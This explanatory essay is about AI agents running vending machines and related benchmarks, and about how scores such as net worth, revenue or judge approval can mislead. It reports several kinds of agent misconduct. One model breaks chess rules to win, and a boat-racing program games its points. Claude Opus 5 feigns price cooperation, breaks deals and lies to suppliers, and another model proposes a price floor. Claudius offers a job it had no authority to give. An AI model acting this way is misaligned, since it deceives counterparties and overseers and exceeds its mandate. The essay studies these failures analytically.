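The best run was genuine, in that the agent tracked its sales, identified its most popular products and noticed that it sold more on weekends. But its score was its net worth, which counted goods at their full purchase price even though it might never sell them. If an agent spends $100 on drinks and leaves them in storage forever, its cash falls by $100, the value of its stock rises by $100, and its score stays the same. The umbrella seller's profit had the same weakness, since it depended on what her unsold umbrellas were worth.

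The same model's shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, went wrong because the agent misjudged both success and failure. It thought its orders had arrived before they had, so it failed to stock the machine. It also assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, but the simulation would end early only if the agent couldn't pay the daily fee for ten days in a row. Because of this mistake, it declared the business closed while it still had money. When it found that the $2 fee was still coming out of its account, it tried to contact the FBI.

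Claude 3.5 Sonnet also summarized each day and commented on whether it had been good or bad, but never reread the summaries. Backlund and Petersson suggest that writing them may still have helped the model to reason. But an agent that doesn't reread its verdicts can't use them to notice that its business is getting worse.

### Changing the figure that counts

In a second version of the test, the score is the agent's money balance after one simulated year. This version adds dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who demand refunds, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, a page by Epoch AI, an organization that tracks AI progress. The published score is the average of five runs.

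An agent can no longer improve its score by hoarding, because unsold goods count for nothing at the end. Counting only cash would be a worse measure for a real shop, because an owner could raise her balance at the end of the year by not restocking, and start January with empty shelves. Cash is a good measure in the simulation because the designers also chose when it ends. The agent needs no stock after that, so it is right to run down its stock as the end approaches.

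Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the simulated year. Epoch AI concludes that even the top models achieve only a small fraction of what a skilled person could. The $63,000 estimate isn't evidence that any person has earned that much.

In *AutoVend* (2026), a newer and harder test, agents manage vending machines at several sites and pay for each restocking visit. Four of the five language models tested did worse than a simple program that followed fixed rules for managing stock. A rule such as "reorder when fewer than ten are left" doesn't mention profit, but an agent can always tell whether to apply it. The result suggests that a program can sometimes make more money by following good rules than by reasoning about how to make money, although whoever writes the rules has to know which ones lead to profit.

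*AutoVend* also mentions other recent tests of online selling in which some results come quickly and others late, or in which payment arrives after the sale. In this respect, they are more realistic than a simulation that reports every sale the next morning, since real businesses often have to act before they know what their last decision earned.

### A real shop that lost money

Real customers can do things that a simulation leaves out. For about a month in 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend*, the agent, which staff called Claudius, chose the products and prices while people from Andon Labs did the physical work.

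The agent's instructions were to "generate profits" by stocking "popular products" from wholesalers. They stated that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. They didn't specify how much profit would be enough, or by when, so the agent could clearly check whether it had gone bankrupt but not whether it had succeeded.

Anthropic judged the shop by its net value, which fell over time. A customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, but the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discount codes to people who asked, and it offered a discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all of its customers. When somebody pointed this out, it announced that it would stop, but it resumed within days.

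The largest fall came after an employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke and others wanted metal cubes too. The agent bought a lot of them and offered them for less than it had paid. The cubes were a success as a popular product, and the customers were no doubt pleased. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. If so, the model was responding to people's satisfaction, which is usually an informative signal for an assistant but is less reliable for a shop, because customers are also satisfied by prices that lose the shop money.

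### A manager with targets

The second phase used newer models and better tools. For example, the agent could now always see what it had paid for each item. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared late in this phase, as the business expanded to New York and London.

Anthropic also gave Claudius a manager, an agent called Seymour Cash, which could set targets such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss. In one message, the manager congratulated Claudius on revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target. It set a target of $15,000 for the quarter, reported $2,649.20 so far, and gave the amount left to reach it as $12,287.25, slightly less than the correct figure of $12,350.80.

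Revenue was also a poor target, because a shop can double its revenue by selling below cost. The manager partly addressed this by forbidding any price with a margin under 50%. Discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away fell by half. Someone who saw only those two figures would have concluded that the manager had made the agent stricter about money.

But the manager tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which gave up an item's whole price instead of part of it. It refused more than 100 requests to treat customers leniently and approved about eight times as many. A rule about margins wouldn't have caught this, since a refund doesn't change the price. Anthropic concluded that the business may have started to make money despite the manager.

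The two agents also sometimes talked to each other through the night. In one exchange, the manager announced an "ultimate final achievement" of $527 and infinite future business on four continents. Claudius agreed that this was the pinnacle of achievement. Neither corrected the other, and Anthropic points out that both ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. Their agreement was therefore weak evidence that they had succeeded.

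Requiring the agent to follow a procedure helped more. Before offering a new product, it now had to research the price and delivery time instead of guessing. It then quoted customers higher prices and longer waits, but these were more realistic. The procedure made one of the agent's assumptions about a sale more likely to be true, though it didn't measure whether the agent was making money.

Some problems would not have appeared in any profit figure. An employee asked for a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, though it had no authority to hire. The original instructions mentioned only profit, but people who want a profitable shop also want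 it to follow the law.

It is hard to know which changes made the shop more profitable, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions over the same period, and employees grew tired of pressing for discounts. Anthropic was also reporting on its own product, though it published many of its failures. Most of the shop's customers were employees trying to trick it. An ordinary shop might be easier to run, but it would have fewer people ready to step in when something went wrong.

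### Winning by the score

A game's score is an obvious signal to use for a program that is supposed to win. In a 2016 OpenAI experiment with the video game *CoastRunners*, the boat-racing program drove in circles, hitting the same targets. It crashed into other boats, caught fire and didn't finish the race, but its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

The program's high score was accurate, and the intended goal was fairly easy to check, since anyone could see that the boat hadn't crossed the finish line. The designers had used points because they assumed that a program that scored well would also race well. This is an example of Goodhart's law where a better test was available, though the program might have learned more slowly from it.

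In 2025, researchers at Palisade Research found that some language models told to beat a strong chess program sometimes tried to win by breaking the rules, even though language models can describe the rules of common games and follow instructions about them.

To do well in a competition, newer models have also done things their operator presumably would not want. In a 2026 test by Andon Labs, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182.

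Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, far more than the other models. It pretended to cooperate on prices while lowering its own, and it lied to suppliers. The final balance doesn't distinguish money made this way from money made by choosing popular drinks.

An operator might object to some of this conduct more than the rest. Agreements to keep prices up are bad for customers and often illegal, so breaking one may do less harm than keeping it. Lying to suppliers is harder to defend, and a real business that did it could lose its suppliers or end up in court. In a simulation that ends after a year, the agent may face neither consequence.

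Retail Systems calls the $11,182 a profit, while Vending Times calls it a balance. If it is a balance and the agents started with money, as in the original test, the winner's profit was smaller. This doesn't affect who won if every agent started with the same amount. The figure is also hard to compare with the $63,000 estimated for a strong human strategy, because the agents in this test competed with one another for customers.

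### Letting another program decide

Vending machines produce a balance, but many tasks that people give to language models, such as finding a suitable flight on a website, don't produce any number. It would take too long for people to check every attempt, so developers often ask another language model to judge whether each attempt succeeded.

AgentRewardBench, a 2025 study by Xing Han Lù and colleagues, compared the verdicts of 12 automatic judges with those of experts on 1,302 attempts by agents to complete tasks on websites. Even the best judge was wrong about roughly 30% of the attempts it called successful. Fixed rules written for each task missed real successes more often, recognizing only a little over half of the attempts that the experts considered successful, partly because an agent can complete a task in a way the rule's author didn't expect.

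Those judges are now old, and newer ones may be more accurate. But the reliability of any judge's approval also depends on how often agents succeed, just as the value of clean accounts as evidence depended on how many shops were profitable. For example, a judge might approve 80% of successful attempts and 15% of failed ones. About 70% of its approvals would then be correct on tasks where agents succeed 30% of the time, but only about 37% on harder tasks where they succeed 10% of the time.

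A developer who tested the judge on the easier tasks would therefore trust it too much on the harder ones. These rates are also of little use unless the experts' verdicts are right. Experts can usually check whether an agent booked the requested flight, but two of them might disagree about whether it chose a *good* flight, and no booking record would show which of them was right.
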